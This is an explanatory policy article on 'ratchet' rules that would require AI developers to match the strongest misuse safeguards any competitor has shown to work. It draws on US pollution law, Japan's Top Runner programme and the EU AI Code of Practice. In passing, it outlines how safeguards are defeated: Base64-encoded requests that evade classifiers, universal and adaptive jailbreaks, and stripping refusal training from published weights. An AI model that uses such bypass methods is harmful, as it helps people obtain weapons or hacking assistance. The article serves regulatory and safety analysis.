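# State-of-the-art and best-available-technology ratchets for AI misuse safeguards

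## What is a safeguard ratchet?

A safeguard ratchet is a rule that requires AI developers to match the strongest protection against misuse that any of them has shown to work. When one company builds a better defence, the standard rises for all the others and does not normally fall again. The idea comes from pollution law, where regulators base limits for the rest of an industry on its cleanest plants.

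The rule exists because nobody knows how to build a safeguard that always holds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent two years attacking companies' models, often in partnership with the companies, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. Newer defences do better. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 attacks for the research organisation FAR.AI and found none that worked broadly against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But they left out attacks that adjust to the target by trial and error, which they describe as particularly effective against the best-defended models. A law that demanded perfect safeguards would ban every capable model, and probably nobody would enforce it.

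A fixed level of protection set by lawmakers would soon become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, while the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. A law that set the first system's resistance as the standard would have required about a fortieth of what was possible six months later. Attackers also adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a single crowd-sourced study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks, and concludes that developers will need to keep testing and refining their safeguards. A ratchet ties the requirement to what the best developer has achieved so far, so lawmakers don't have to guess the right level in advance.

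### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model to cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. The main types act at different points in a model's development and use.

The first safeguard is training-data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues judge this promising against complex harms such as weapons development and less so against simple ones such as offensive text. Training sets are so large that a developer can hardly be sure of having removed everything. Some dangerous knowledge is also valuable, such as the coding skills that both banks and criminals can use.

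Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Developers may add adversarial training, in which they write attacks and train the model to resist them. This helps, but outsiders keep inventing attacks that the training did not include.

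Classifiers are separate models or detectors that screen the main model's inputs, outputs or internal signals. If the model starts to comply with a harmful request, a classifier can still block the answer. Attackers can evade text classifiers by disguising a request, for example by encoding it in Base64. Timm and colleagues therefore also recommend detectors that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These are often harder to fool because the disguise has to work on the model's own processing as well as on the text.

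Access limits control who may use a model and how. A company can ban accounts, reserve risky functions for vetted customers, or keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers. Publishing the weights undoes many of the other safeguards, because anyone who downloads them can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the classifiers, and the developer cannot repair that copy. Data filtering holds up better after publication, though the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how well it works in practice.

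Most leading developers stack several of these, in the hope that one layer catches what another misses. A ratchet therefore requires developers to match the performance of the whole stack, and two companies may reach the same level with quite different layers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work only on one question, or one phrasing of it. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It is more serious because someone planning an attack has many questions and does not want to find a new jailbreak for each one. Timm and colleagues wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 percent) in a domain. The universal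 jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

### Four kinds of requirement

Lawmakers who want better safeguards can write the duty in several ways, and a relative standard is only one of them.

The simplest kind of safeguard requirement prescribes a procedure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An inspector can check this easily, and a developer knows exactly what to do. But Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A company could fully comply with this one without running a classifier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about AI policy in general, that governments may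 entrench measures that do not work if they act too early.

A fixed performance target specifies a result and lets developers choose the cheapest way to reach it. A statute could use the FAR.AI threshold, for instance, and forbid the release of any model on which an attack from an official test set succeeds with 75 percent of the requests in a domain. But both the threshold and the test set would become outdated. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because companies patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. If the official test set never changed, it would soon measure little more than whether developers had patched the attacks in it.

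A cap on residual harm directly addresses what the public cares about. The law might require a developer to show that its model has less than a one in ten thousand chance per year of giving decisive help to a mass-casualty attack. This is hard to show because it requires estimating how many people will try, how skilled they are, and what they could have done without the model. Jailbreak tests are not enough to establish the risk. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, since the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

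Companies sometimes reason this way about their own products. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic based that standard on the danger of the model, without reference to other companies' performance. A cap on harm can hold back even the developer with the best defences in the industry, which a purely relative standard cannot do.

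A relative standard defines a developer's duty by what other developers achieve. FAR.AI has published a voluntary one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes as a shared floor of defences that other developers already run. Timm and colleagues favour this approach for its simplicity, because saying how robust a model should be requires a detailed account of the attackers, whereas it is fairly easy to say that a model should have known defences already in wide use. Under the first version, a model should withstand 67 listed attack techniques, alone and in combination. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defences advance, so the standard could move upward somewhat as a ratchet does, though no developer has a duty to meet it.

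A relative standard is useful because a developer cannot easily claim that a safeguard is impossible when a competitor has already built it. But the standard depends on what developers have achieved, so it will be low for any kind of misuse that every developer is bad at stopping, and a company can comply in full while its model remains dangerous. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that a model that meets the Minimal Standard may still be insecure.

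Competition can produce some of the same improvement without any law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top": a company publishes a safety technique, others adopt it, and good practices attract recruits and customers whom rivals also want. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own strategy. Even if it is accurate, the pressure falls mainly on companies that compete for the same people and customers. A developer that does not mind losing them can ignore it, whereas a ratchet would impose a duty.

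### Best practice, best available technology and state of the art

A rule that requires developers to match "the best" needs to define that standard. Three terms are in common use, and writers on AI do not always distinguish between them. For example, Timm and colleagues write that best-practice defences are enough to meet the Minimal Standard, but also that a system that fails the Minimal Standard lacks state-of-the-art security.

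Best practice is what competent developers commonly do. State of the art is the most advanced approach that anyone has shown to work, and it may be well ahead of common practice. Best available technology, a term from pollution law, means the most effective control that is technically available and that the industry can afford.

Suppose that most developers train refusals and screen text. Three of them also run detectors on the model's activations, at modest expense, and one checks every answer several times, which doubles the cost of running the model. Screening text is best practice, and the repeated checking is the state of the art. The activation detectors are probably the best available technology, unless the industry can afford the doubled cost. The Minimal Standard is a best-practice rule under this classification because it relies on defences that several frontier developers already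 have in production. A ratchet can use any of the three levels, but it puts the most pressure on developers to improve their safeguards when it follows the state of the art.

### The rule in notation

The rule fits on one line:

$$R_{t+1} = \max\{R_t,\ Q(A_t)\}$$

Here $R_t$ is the requirement in period $t$, on a scale where higher means safer, such as the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. $A_t$ is the list of scores that the developers in the reference set have achieved with safeguards that pass a cost test. $Q$ is a statistic that summarizes the list as one number, such as the highest score or the median. After the regulator announces $R_{t+1}$, developers have a lead time of $L$ periods to reach it.

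The rule is a ratchet because it takes the maximum of the old requirement and the new statistic. The requirement rises if the new statistic is higher and otherwise stays the same, even if a new attack halves every developer's score and no developer meets the requirement any longer.

An invented example shows how much the other parts matter. Suppose the requirement today is 4 hours, and five developers have safeguards that withstand attack for 1, 2, 6, 10 and 40 hours. The table gives the next requirement, in hours, under three statistics.

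| Statistic | All five count | The 40-hour safeguard fails the cost test | Two more developers join, at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Second-highest score | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Median | 6 | 4 | 4 (the median is 2, so the old requirement stands) |

The reference set determines whose performance counts. It might include every developer of advanced models or only the largest, and it might include laboratory results or only results from products on sale. Including weak developers lowers the requirement if it is based on the median score, as the last column shows, but makes no difference if it is based on the highest. Developers that publish their weights are a difficult case because they cannot rely on classifiers staying switched on. Timm and colleagues tested only models whose weights are not public.

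The choice of statistic determines how far the requirement exceeds what most developers achieve. Using the highest score sets the most demanding requirement, but the whole industry is then held to a single result, which may be partly due to a lenient test. In the FAR.AI study, for example, the automated graders missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers had identified. Using the second-highest score or an average of the top few makes the requirement somewhat less demanding but also less vulnerable to a fluke.

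A cost test excludes safeguards that work but have excessive drawbacks, such as heavy use of computing power or harm to honest users. An oversensitive classifier, for example, might block a virologist's legitimate questions. The result of the test will differ between domains. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse that few legitimate requests resemble may be easier to block without hindering useful work. A safeguard that passes the test for biological weapons might fail it for hacking, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

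The lead time is the period between setting a requirement and the date by which everyone must meet it. Timm and colleagues believe that the most robust safeguards they tested resulted from more than a year of repeated work on layered defences. Developers who can read the leading developer's publications should need less time, but a deadline of a few weeks would probably lead to hasty copies or withdrawn products. A long deadline, however, keeps weakly defended models on sale until it expires. If the lead time were a year and defences kept improving as fast as they did between the two systems in the British comparison, the required level would always be well behind the level the best developers had reached.

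## How do pollution and energy rules make the best performers everyone's standard?

Pollution regulators have been choosing reference sets, statistics, cost tests and lead times for about fifty years. The fullest examples come from two US laws, the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. Under both, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies the cleanest plants in an industry and uses their results to set limits for the rest. The European Union has a similar scheme for large industrial plants, and Japan has one for the energy use of appliances and cars.

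The national water limits depend on what treatment equipment can achieve, not on the state of the river that receives the waste. A refinery on a wide estuary has to meet the same limit as one on a small stream. This spares EPA from tracing each plant's waste to particular sick fish or people, which is often as hard as estimating how many attacks an AI model makes possible. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* explains that the Act also protects individual rivers through separate rules, which officials can use to put further limits in a plant's permit. These harm-based limits apply where matching the best plants would still leave the water too dirty. An AI law could add a cap on harm to a ratchet in the same way.

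### The Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 prohibits factories and power plants from discharging pollutants into US waters without a permit. EPA writes national limits industry by industry, in regulations called effluent guidelines (effluent is liquid waste), and state agencies or EPA's regional offices copy those limits into each plant's permit. There are guidelines for 59 industries, according to the federal appeals ruling *Waterkeeper Alliance v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). Inorganic chemical manufacturing alone has dozens of subdivisions, such as aluminium chloride production. These divisions largely determine the reference set, because a plant's limits normally come from the results of other plants that make the same kind of product.

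To write a limit, EPA collects data on an industry's wastewater, treatment methods and finances. It identifies the best treatment the industry can afford and bases the limit on how well that treatment performs. Plants do not have to install the equipment EPA studied. A company can meet the limit with a cheaper filter or by using less of the toxic ingredient.

The Act required existing plants to improve in two stages. Its *Effluent limitations* section in the U.S. Code gave them until July 1977 to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available" (BPT). They then had to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable" (BAT) for toxic pollutants and many others.

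EPA bases BPT on the average results of exemplary plants of various ages and sizes, and BAT on the results of the best plant. In the terms used earlier for AI, BPT is a demanding version of best practice, while BAT can come close to the state of the art.

The two standards also treat cost differently. The U.S. Code requires EPA to consider the total cost of a BPT technology in relation to the pollution it prevents, so an expensive treatment that removes little can fail the test. For BAT, EPA must consider cost but does not have to weigh it against the benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* explains that BPT does not require an industry to spend as much as it possibly could on pollution control, while BAT comes much closer to requiring that.

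*Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), a proposed EPA rule for power plants, describes how the agency usually decides whether a BAT limit is affordable by looking at the finances of the whole industry or subdivision. A limit can therefore pass the test even if the owner of one struggling plant cannot afford it. That owner may ask for a modified limit, but must show that the plant will use as much technology as the owner can afford and will still make reasonable progress towards eliminating its discharges. The Supreme Court did not extend this consideration to the BPT stage, so an owner cannot avoid the lower level by showing that it is unaffordable. Small AI developers would certainly ask for similar relief from a ratchet, and the two stages suggest one possible answer, which is to require every developer to meet a basic level and allow some flexibility above it.

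EPA can also set BPT limits stricter than any plant in the industry currently meets, if existing performance is uniformly inadequate and EPA finds the necessary technology practical to apply. BAT limits, too, can be stricter than what the industry as a whole is achieving. If EPA finds that plants could afford to stop discharging a pollutant altogether, the Act requires it to make them stop. An AI regulator with the same power could, for example, find that a detector developers use only for biological weapons would also work for explosives, and require them to use it for explosives before any product on sale did so.

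Plants have to meet BAT limits as quickly as practicable, and at most three years after EPA issues them. The final deadline, March 1989, has long passed. In practice, plants can get more than three years. EPA issued a major rule for power plants in 2015, and as of 2019 officials could still give a plant until the end of 2023 to meet parts of it.

### The single best plant

In *Kennecott v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1985), metals companies challenged EPA's new discharge limits in the Fourth Circuit. The companies produced much of the country's copper, lead and zinc, or recycled lead from old batteries. They said the limits were unachievable and would impose heavy costs on them and their customers. EPA replied that the companies discharged more than three million pounds of pollutants a year, including lead, cadmium and arsenic, and that the technology to prevent this existed.

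The Fourth Circuit ruled for EPA, explaining that BAT rests on the best-run plant, not the average one, and describing that plant as a pilot that "acts as a beacon to show what is possible". The Fifth Circuit has likewise held that Congress wanted BAT limits to follow the single best-performing plant in an industry. Neither standard requires most companies to have adopted a technology before the regulator can base a limit on it. This makes it harder for an industry to keep the standard low by agreeing, openly or tacitly, not to improve.

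The companies in *Kennecott* challenged EPA's choice of data, its statistics and its economics, and they lost largely because the court deferred to the agency on these technical questions. It held that EPA must consider an industry's data but need not accept them. A regulator without that latitude would struggle to run a ratchet, because companies usually know the most about their own equipment and have a reason to say they cannot repeat a competitor's results. The same would be true of AI developers, who could argue that a rival's classifier works only with the rival's model.

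### A pond from 1982

The courts can also act when a regulator sets the standard too low. The best example is the water pollution limits for steam-electric power plants, most of which burn coal or gas. EPA had last updated these limits in 1982, when plants usually treated wastewater in surface impoundments, which are ponds where solid particles sink to the bottom. These ponds remove little of the selenium, boron and other substances that dissolve in the water.

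In its 2015 rule, EPA moved most of the industry's waste to modern methods. Wastewater from the equipment that removes sulphur from smoke would go through chemical treatment, which turns dissolved metals into solids, and then through tanks where bacteria remove more of the pollution. Plants would move their ash dry, which creates no wastewater. But EPA kept the pond as the best available technology for leachate, the liquid that seeps through ash landfills and out of ponds, and for "legacy" wastewater, which a plant had produced before its deadline for meeting the new limits.

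Environmental groups challenged both exceptions. EPA answered that plants often mix old wastewater from several sources, and that it lacked data on how well the newer treatments would work on the mixture. It also said that nobody had sent it the information it needed to set a stricter limit on leachate, and that leachate was a very small part of the industry's pollution. But the industry polluted so much that leachate from power plants alone would have been the eighteenth-largest source of water pollution in the country, ahead of the entire coal mining industry.

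The Fifth Circuit threw out both exceptions in 2019. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), the court found that EPA had acted arbitrarily over legacy wastewater and, in the leachate rule, had confused BAT with BPT in a way the Act does not allow. The judges relied mostly on EPA's own findings. EPA had written that ponds were "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants and had refused to accept them for the same wastewater if a plant produced it after the deadline. It had also acknowledged that several plants already treated mixed wastewater chemically. The court reasoned that a shortage of data about the alternatives did not make a method with a long record of poor results the best one available.

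A similar argument could arise over AI safeguards if a regulator had good test results for an old text filter but few for newer detectors. The regulator might name the filter as the best technology because it was the only one it could describe precisely. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, that reason would not justify the choice if the regulator already knew that attackers routinely got past the filter.

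The ruling did not itself clean up any water, because the court left the choice of technology to EPA and sent the rule back. EPA issued strict new limits five years later, in 2024. In 2025 it announced that it would reconsider them, and at the end of that year it postponed many of the deadlines. More than forty years after the 1982 rule, EPA is still deciding what should replace the pond. In May 2026 it proposed looser limits for leachate that escapes into the ground without passing through a collection system, which it estimates would save power plants between $446 million and $1.09 billion a year. It says its 2024 analysis left out the cost of capturing and pumping the contaminated groundwater, and may not have fully accounted for closed plants having no revenue to pay for treatment. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, another appeals court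 has paused the lawsuits against the 2024 limits while EPA reconsiders them.

The dispute in 2026 is about the cost test, while the one in 2019 was about which technology works best. Either the cost test or the choice of technology can keep a BAT standard weak, and new cost figures are easier to find than new arguments that ponds are effective. AI developers' costs would be at least as open to argument, because the harm that safeguards do to honest users has no market price.

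### Why the limits go out of date

The Act requires EPA to review BAT limits at least every five years, revise the industry guidelines every year "if appropriate", and publish a plan for this work every other year. This would have been a fairly fast ratchet if EPA had always tightened limits as treatment improved. But the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, found that EPA had not updated the guidelines for 40 of the 59 industries in at least thirty years, including 17 that dated from the 1970s.

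According to the *Waterkeeper* case, EPA screens all 59 industries, selects a few for a preliminary review, and then studies one or several of those in detail, which can take years. It decides whether to start writing a new rule only after that study. An industry that drops out at the screening stage keeps its old limits until the next cycle.

In the cycle that led to the lawsuit, EPA screened industries by ranking them on the concentration of pollutants in their wastewater. It later ranked them by total quantity of pollutants and got very different results, but it did not change which industries it chose to study further. Neither ranking measured how much treatment technology had improved. The limits for oil refineries dated from the 1980s, and environmental groups told EPA that far better equipment was now available. EPA answered that refineries had not ranked high compared with other industries.

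*Water Pollution*, a 2012 report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that EPA take better account of advances in treatment when it screens industries. EPA agreed in principle with two of the report's recommendations but said it did not have the resources to make another workable. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against EPA over seven industries, including refining, fertilisers and pesticides, partly because the agency had failed to properly consider advances in pollution control. The court accepted that EPA does not have to revise every outdated guideline, but told it to reconsider or explain itself more fully.

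EPA's focus on the dirtiest industries is understandable, since its staff is limited and those industries may well offer the largest gains. But a ratchet depends on finding where practice has fallen behind the best equipment, and an industry in the middle of a pollution ranking can still be decades behind. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by reviewing safeguards only in the areas with the most reported misuse. It would then miss a large improvement in defences against biological weapons, where there may be no reported attacks until a catastrophic one.

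The rule defined earlier rises automatically whenever the chosen statistic does, but under the Clean Water Act every increase needs a new study, a new regulation and usually a new lawsuit. EPA received more than 200,000 comments on the power plant rule it proposed in 2013. If lawmakers want an AI standard that keeps up with defences, they would need either to fix the formula in advance, so that only the measurement has to be repeated, or to give the regulator a firm deadline and enough staff to meet it.

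### The best 12 percent

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act comes closer to a formula. It limits toxic air pollutants such as mercury, benzene and asbestos, mainly from plants that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one of them or 25 tons a year of several combined. EPA groups these plants by industry and sets limits for each group. The law says the limits must require the greatest reduction in emissions that EPA considers achievable after weighing cost, energy use and other effects on health and the environment.

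Congress also set minimum levels of strictness, known as floors, for EPA's limits. For a new plant, the limit must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. For existing plants in the larger industries, it must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. EPA can consider cost when deciding whether to go beyond the floor, but cannot use it to justify a limit weaker than the floor.

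An invented industry shows how to calculate one. Suppose it has 50 plants, and that EPA knows the emissions of all of them in grams of mercury per tonne of product. Twelve percent of 50 is 6. The cleanest six plants emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams, the seventh emits 8, and a typical plant emits 20. The floor for existing plants is

$$F_{\text{existing}} = \frac{2+3+4+4+5+6}{6} = 4 \text{ grams per tonne.}$$

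The typical plant would have to cut its emissions by 80 percent. The limit is the average of the cleanest six plants, so the two of them that emit 5 and 6 grams would also have to improve. A new plant would have to match the best one, which emits 2 grams.

The result depends on which plants EPA knows about. If it had data for only 25 plants, without the four cleanest, the best 12 percent would be three plants with 5, 6 and 8 grams. The floor would then be about 6.3 grams, more than 50 percent higher. Companies that keep good results to themselves therefore make the standard easier for everyone else to meet. This would matter even more for AI, where one developer's excellent but unpublished safeguard could leave the requirement too weak for the whole industry.

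Section 112 also leaves out of the average some plants that reached very low emissions only shortly before EPA proposed or issued the standard. If the 2-gram plant had installed its equipment a year before the proposal and the exclusion applied to it, the 8-gram plant would replace it in the average and the floor would rise to 5 grams. The exclusion keeps a recent improvement from immediately tightening the limit on existing plants, which may reduce the penalty for innovating. But the calculation can then ignore the newest and most useful evidence of what is possible. An 18-month-old AI safeguard may be obsolete, so a similar exclusion in AI would make the reference set much less useful.

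A standard based on the average of the top few is gentler than one based on the single best result, but the difference shrinks if the regulator repeats the calculation. Suppose that every plant in the example gets down to 4 grams and none does more than it has to. The cleanest six now emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 grams, for an average of 3.5. Once the others comply with that, the next average is about 3.2. After enough rounds, the standard approaches the best plant's 2 grams, even though nobody has invented anything new. So for a ratchet that rises regularly, the choice between an average and the top score mostly determines how quickly the others have to catch up. The choice matters more where the best result was a fluke or some companies cannot copy it, because the process would then stall or require the impossible.

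A percentage would be a poor choice for frontier AI because the industry is small. With ten developers, the best 12 percent is about one company, so the average would be that company's score. A fixed number of developers, such as the top three, would work better.

Three other provisions of section 112 would be useful in a law on AI safeguards:

- The measures that EPA relies on may not compromise any company's patents or trade secrets. A plant may have to match its competitor's emissions, but this gives it no right to see the competitor's designs.
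- EPA has to put research laboratories in a separate category so that it treats them fairly. An AI law could do something similar for experimental models that outsiders cannot use.
- EPA can remove an industry from the list if no plant in it gives even the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. The equivalent for AI would exempt models too weak to help with a serious attack, so that the developer of a small translation model need not match the defences of a frontier laboratory.

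The Act is weaker on speed. EPA must revise its list of industries at least every eight years, where revision is appropriate. For industries added after the original list, Congress gave EPA until November 2000 or two years from the listing, whichever was later, to issue standards. A formula determines how strict the floor must be, but EPA still has to collect the data and issue the rule.

The table compares the standards in the two American statutes.

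| Standard | Whose performance counts | Statistic | How cost counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, BPT | Exemplary plants of various ages and sizes | Average | EPA weighs it against the benefits |
| Clean Water Act, BAT | The best plant, which may be a pilot | Best result | The industry must be able to afford the limit |
| Clean Air Act, existing plants in larger industries | Plants with known emissions, except some recent improvers | Average of the best 12 percent, as a minimum | Only in deciding whether to go beyond the minimum |
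| Clean Air Act, new plants | Similar plants | Best result, as a minimum | Only in deciding whether to go beyond the minimum |

### Europe and Japan

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive relies more heavily on negotiation among experts. Governments, companies and environmental groups exchange data on the techniques that plants use and what these achieve. The results go into reference documents for each industry, and the authorities that issue permits use the emission ranges in them to set limits. A range gives local officials more discretion than a single number does, but it also creates a risk that many of them will choose the lenient end, so that other plants don't have to match the best ones.

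Japan's Top Runner programme applies the idea to products. The government finds the most efficient product of a given type on the market, such as a refrigerator or a car, and uses it to set a target for a later year. Manufacturers have to meet the target on average across what they sell, so a company can still sell an inefficient refrigerator if it sells enough efficient ones to make up for it. Averaging makes sense for electricity because a kilowatt-hour saved is worth the same in any kitchen.

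An average across products would be a bad rule for misuse safeguards, so a ratchet for AI would have to apply to each dangerous model separately. Suppose a developer offers one model that resists expert attackers for 40 hours and another, nearly as capable, that resists them for one hour. The average is more than 20 hours, but anyone who wants help with a weapon will use the second model.

### What does not carry over to AI

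A microgram of selenium per litre means the same in every laboratory, and EPA cannot enforce a numerical limit on a pollutant until there is an approved test method for it. Resistance to jailbreaks has no equally settled unit. The number of hours a safeguard survives depends on the testers' skill, the attacks they already know, and the computing power they can use. Even counting successful attacks is difficult, as the graders' errors in the FAR.AI study showed. A regulator could still compare safeguards by giving the same testers the same budget in the same month, but scores from different years or laboratories could not be reliably compared.

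The larger difference is that attackers adapt to a safeguard, while pollutants do not adapt to a filter. Attackers study the safeguard, share what they learn and return with new methods. Pollution treatment also works less well under some conditions. Settling ponds at power plants are less effective when the water is acidic, and in cold weather the upper layer can sink and stir up the solids at the bottom. But once engineers understand the effect of cold weather, they can plan for it every winter. A well-maintained treatment plant that removed 95 percent of a metal last year will probably do so again, whereas a classifier that stopped the same share of attacks may stop far fewer now, even if it hasn't changed.

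A water regulator can measure the best plant once and use the number for years. An AI regulator that did the same would run into the fixed-test-set problem described earlier. To avoid it, the regulator would need to retest the best safeguards regularly with new attacks. It would also have to decide what to do when a new attack defeats everyone's safeguards, which has no close counterpart in wastewater treatment.

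Another problem is that a full public description of the best classifier might help attackers get around it. EPA can publish a detailed description of the best treatment system for public comment because publishing the details doesn't make the system worse at removing arsenic. To keep a classifier's details secret, an AI regulator would have to base the standard partly on evidence that outsiders could not check, and smaller developers would have more trouble finding out how to comply.

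Exceptions also do more harm in AI. When EPA gives one poor plant a weaker limit, the river below it is dirtier, but the improvements at other plants still help. Attackers, however, can choose which model to use. If nine developers adopt excellent safeguards and a tenth gets an exemption for a model of similar ability, much of the misuse can move to the tenth. This strengthens the case for a ratchet, because the greatest benefit comes from raising the weakest developers' standards rather than pushing the leader further ahead. But relief for small or struggling companies should depend on what their models can do, because a small developer can offer a model as dangerous as a large competitor's, whereas a small chemical plant usually has less waste to discharge.

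AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, because developers should be able to meet new standards faster. The Clean Water Act's three-year limit gives companies time to design and build physical equipment. Adding a classifier requires engineers, training data and computing power, but no construction. Developers also replace their models far more often than utilities replace power stations, so a strict standard for new models, like the Clean Air Act's standard for new plants, could cover most use within a year or two. Old models would still need their own deadline, or they would remain under weaker rules, as power plants' legacy wastewater did.

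## Does any AI law or proposal already require developers to match the best?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States clearly requires developers to match the strongest misuse safeguard that a competitor has shown to work. The European Union comes closest. Developers that sign its code of practice promise to keep some of their safety work at the state of the art, but it is debatable whether the promise covers the safeguards themselves. American state laws make developers publish safety plans but let them decide how strict the plans are. Two American proposals go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a federal regulator to set a floor that rises as safeguards improve, and Representative Sam Liccardo of California wants to protect companies from some state lawsuits if they match the best.

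### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from frontier capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Developers can sign the Code or comply with the Act in another way, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Misuse safeguards matter most for the first three.

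The independent experts who led the drafting expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. It is reasonable to ask a dozen rich companies to keep up with the forefront of research, but the hundredth developer covered would find it much harder.

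The Code's glossary separates best practice from the state of the art. Best practice is whatever the covered developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories have to reach different levels in different parts of their work:

| Part of the developer's work | Level that signatories must reach |
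|---|---|
| Safety framework | State of the art, with regular updates |
| Tests of what the model can and tends to do | At least state of the art |
| Modelling and estimating the risks | At least state of the art |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate |
| Misuse safeguards | Appropriate, and robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks |
| Protection against theft of the model | Appropriate to the attackers the developer plans for |

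In a safety framework, the developer describes how it assesses its models and what safeguards it will add as they become more dangerous. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to keep this framework "at least state-of-the-art". The developer must review it every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. The listed examples include a serious incident and a safeguard that has become less effective. A competitor's better safeguard is not among them, although the list is open-ended.

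Measure 5.1 covers the safeguards themselves. It requires only that they be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and does not use the phrase "state of the art". Its examples include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but developers do not have to use any particular one.

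### What does "appropriate" require?

Suppose two competing developers have both signed the Code. One screens text with a classifier that an expert can defeat in an hour, while the other uses activation detectors that take ten hours to defeat. Whether the first developer has to catch up depends on how strictly the word "appropriate" can be read.

The argument that a developer does have to catch up starts with recital (a), one of the Code's introductory paragraphs, where the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. If "appropriate" means the same thing in Measure 5.1, the state of the art is the normal level for safeguards too. The exception would rarely help anyone. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a developer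 could hardly show that an older classifier conclusively rules out misuse.

The framework clause supports the same conclusion. A developer has to describe its measures for reducing risk in the framework and carry them out. It would be odd to call a framework state-of-the-art if it relied on a text filter that specialists knew was obsolete. Recital (i) also calls for the chapter to be interpreted in a way that serves its purpose and keeps it effective as AI develops, which favours a standard that changes with the technology.

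On this reading, the Code would contain a very demanding ratchet. Its definition of the state of the art has no cost test, unlike the American BAT standard, and "the forefront of relevant research" could include a laboratory result that no company has put into a product. The general principle that measures should be proportionate to the risk would soften the requirement somewhat.

The opposing argument rests mainly on the wording. The drafters required "at least state-of-the-art" model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates, so they could have required the same of safeguards, but they wrote "appropriate" instead. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether a developer achieves this through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced, so best practice can be appropriate. Recital (i) does not establish a ratchet either, because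 it also provides that defined terms have their glossary meaning. Recitals in EU texts normally explain the operative clauses without adding duties, and this one is qualified by the word "often".

The reporting rules require signatories to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and to update it if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The rules list a material improvement in the state of the art of *evaluating* models as one example, but they list no equivalent improvement in safeguards.

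If this narrower interpretation is right, the binding requirement on the developer in the example is that its remaining risk be acceptable. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and justifies both to the AI Office. It may keep the one-hour classifier if it can show that the model would be of little use to an attacker anyway. The requirement is a cap on residual harm, though unusually the developer proposes its level.

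The narrower interpretation fits the text better, but the recital still has some force. In practice, it probably puts the burden on developers to justify using anything weaker than the state of the art. Signatories must also record why they chose a particular best practice or more advanced measure, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. Both interpretations lead to the same result when a developer plainly cannot show that its risk is acceptable without a better safeguard, but they differ when it has a plausible but unproven case that the risk is low. The second situation is likely to be the usual one because the harm from misuse is so hard to estimate.

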